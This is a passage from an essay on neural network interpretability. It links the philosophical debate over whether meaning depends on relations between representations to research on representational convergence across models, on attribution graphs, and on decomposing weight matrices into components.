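The activations look nothing alike, but the distances between them are the same in both networks. The dog is 1 from the cat and 5 from the lorry, and the cat is about 5.1 from the lorry. When Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to classify colours, the distances agreed well even between networks whose inputs encoded the colours differently. Churchland took this result as the answer to Fodor and Lepore.

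It answers the objection about axes, but meaning cannot consist only of relative position. On the weekday circle, moving every label forward by one day leaves all the distances the same, so the distances alone cannot determine which point is Monday. Laakso and Cottrell knew which points to compare because they had given both networks the same inputs. Their method therefore depends, as atomism does, on a connection between activations and things outside the network.

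The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2024) proposes that models converge on a shared representation as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Its main evidence comes from comparing the k nearest neighbours of many captioned images in an image model with those in a language model. The score for each image is the share of neighbours that appear in both lists, so 3 matches out of 10 give a score of 0.3.

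Larger models can get higher scores by chance, partly because they have more layers and researchers report the best-matching pair. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for this by shuffling which items correspond and seeing how high the scores still go. If c is the score that shuffled data rarely exceed, the corrected score is

(score − c) / (1 − c)

If c is 0.1, a score of 0.3 becomes about 0.22. After this correction, overlap among near neighbours still grew with model size, but there was little evidence that the overall geometry converged.

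You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, think that this comparison mixed up two questions. Neighbour overlap depends only on which items are related, while the usual global measures also depend on how far apart they are. They therefore devised a global measure that ignores distance. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network, and counted how many links two models had in common. This overlap also survived the correction and generally grew with the models' capability. Agreement became much weaker when they required matching distances as well, by giving each shared link the weight

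exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models, after scaling, and a smaller τ is stricter. If one length is 10 per cent greater than the other, the link counts for 0.91 when τ is 1 and almost nothing when τ is 0.01. It is hardly surprising that few links pass so strict a test. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) adds that the apparent lack of global convergence can result from correcting a maximum over layers, so that question remains open.

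Churchland's answer depends more on similar relations than on identical distances, and the evidence for similar relations is fairly good. Fodor and Lepore's conclusion that differing minds share nothing therefore looks too strong for networks, even if some of a feature's meaning depends on other features. But these experiments compare whole activations for whole images and captions. Two models could represent the same captions as similar while their activations still divide into different features, just as autoencoders with different random seeds find different features in a single model.

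### Taking the role as the unit

If a feature's role matters, researchers could describe that role directly. An attribution graph does this for one prompt. Its nodes are the active parts of the network, and its arrows show how strongly each part influenced later ones. The parts are often latents of a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input. The graph could show that the network is using a latent labelled with a narrow topic to make a verb plural.

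Attribution graphs leave out part of the role, however. Suppose that two features both have strength 1. A small increase in either feature raises the output by the same amount whether the next layer computes the earlier formula for "and", ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1), or just z₁ + z₂. The graph has two arrows of strength 1 in both cases, although only the first calculation requires both features. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own graphs in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, where they say that nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. They also had to reduce one example, in which a model closes an angle bracket, to 14 components, but found the full calculation far more intricate.

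Their main proposal is to divide up the weights instead of the activations. The reasoning, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) puts it, is that training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, so that is a natural place to look for them. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple components:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component measures how far an activation extends along its input direction, v, and outputs that amount along its output direction, u, so it is already a small piece of the network's calculation.

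There are many ways to write a matrix as a sum of components. For example, the matrix that leaves every activation in a plane unchanged can have one component for each axis or one for each diagonal. If the network's activations always lie on one of the axes, each activation needs only one component from the first division but two from the second. The reverse is true if they always lie on a diagonal. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out in *Weights Read and Write Features* that the weights alone do not determine which division is better.

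An earlier version of the method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), already required the components to add up to the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues also want each component to be simple and as few as possible to be needed for any one input. Most importantly, researchers must be able to remove the unneeded components in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output much. Without this condition, someone could invent a separate component for every text, switch on only the right one each time, and reproduce the output perfectly while learning nothing about the network. During training, an opposing procedure therefore searches for the combinations of removals that change the output most.

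They applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. When they increased the number of available components up to eightfold, the method still used between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all their latents. This is some evidence that the method avoids feature splitting. Many components had recognisable functions, and those in attention layers usually spanned several heads. One responded to forms of "to be" and worked with others that responded to "it" or "there".

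Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a component that was active on the first character of emoticons. They changed only the direction it wrote to, which made the model turn emoticons into surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning with 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked a favourable case. But their edit needed no training examples, because they knew what the component read and wrote.

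Such components come closer than directions to what Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought distributed networks lacked, because they are permanent parts of the network and each is needed on some occasions and idle on others. They are not beliefs, though, since responding to emoticons is very different from believing that dogs have fur. Removing the idle components can also still affect the model's predictions. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the predictions had changed moderately, by 0.83 on a standard measure (the KL divergence), but after 320 steps they had changed by 40. Keeping only the components rated as necessary for each input left the model predicting about as well as it had after 8 to 12 per cent of its original training.

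The method is harder to apply to larger models. Cao and colleagues tested it on one matrix of Gemma 2 2B by asking a language model to find the odd one out in a set of texts that otherwise all activated the same component. The language model was right 20 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. With their own method, which ties each component to one feature in the activations that it reads or writes, the score was 62 per cent. They have also used their method on a model with 8 billion parameters. But it learns those features with much the same objective as a sparse autoencoder, so it may share some of its faults.

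Both methods still use labels based on inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues describe most components by the words that activate them, and a researcher learns little from the direction a component writes to without knowing which later components read it. Cao and colleagues rank connections between components by multiplying how strongly the two are active together by how closely the direction one writes to matches the direction the other reads. They used this ranking to trace a known circuit for identifying who received something, and recovered components for steps such as detecting a repeated name. To understand any of these components, a reader needs to know about a handful of others in the circuit, but not the whole network.
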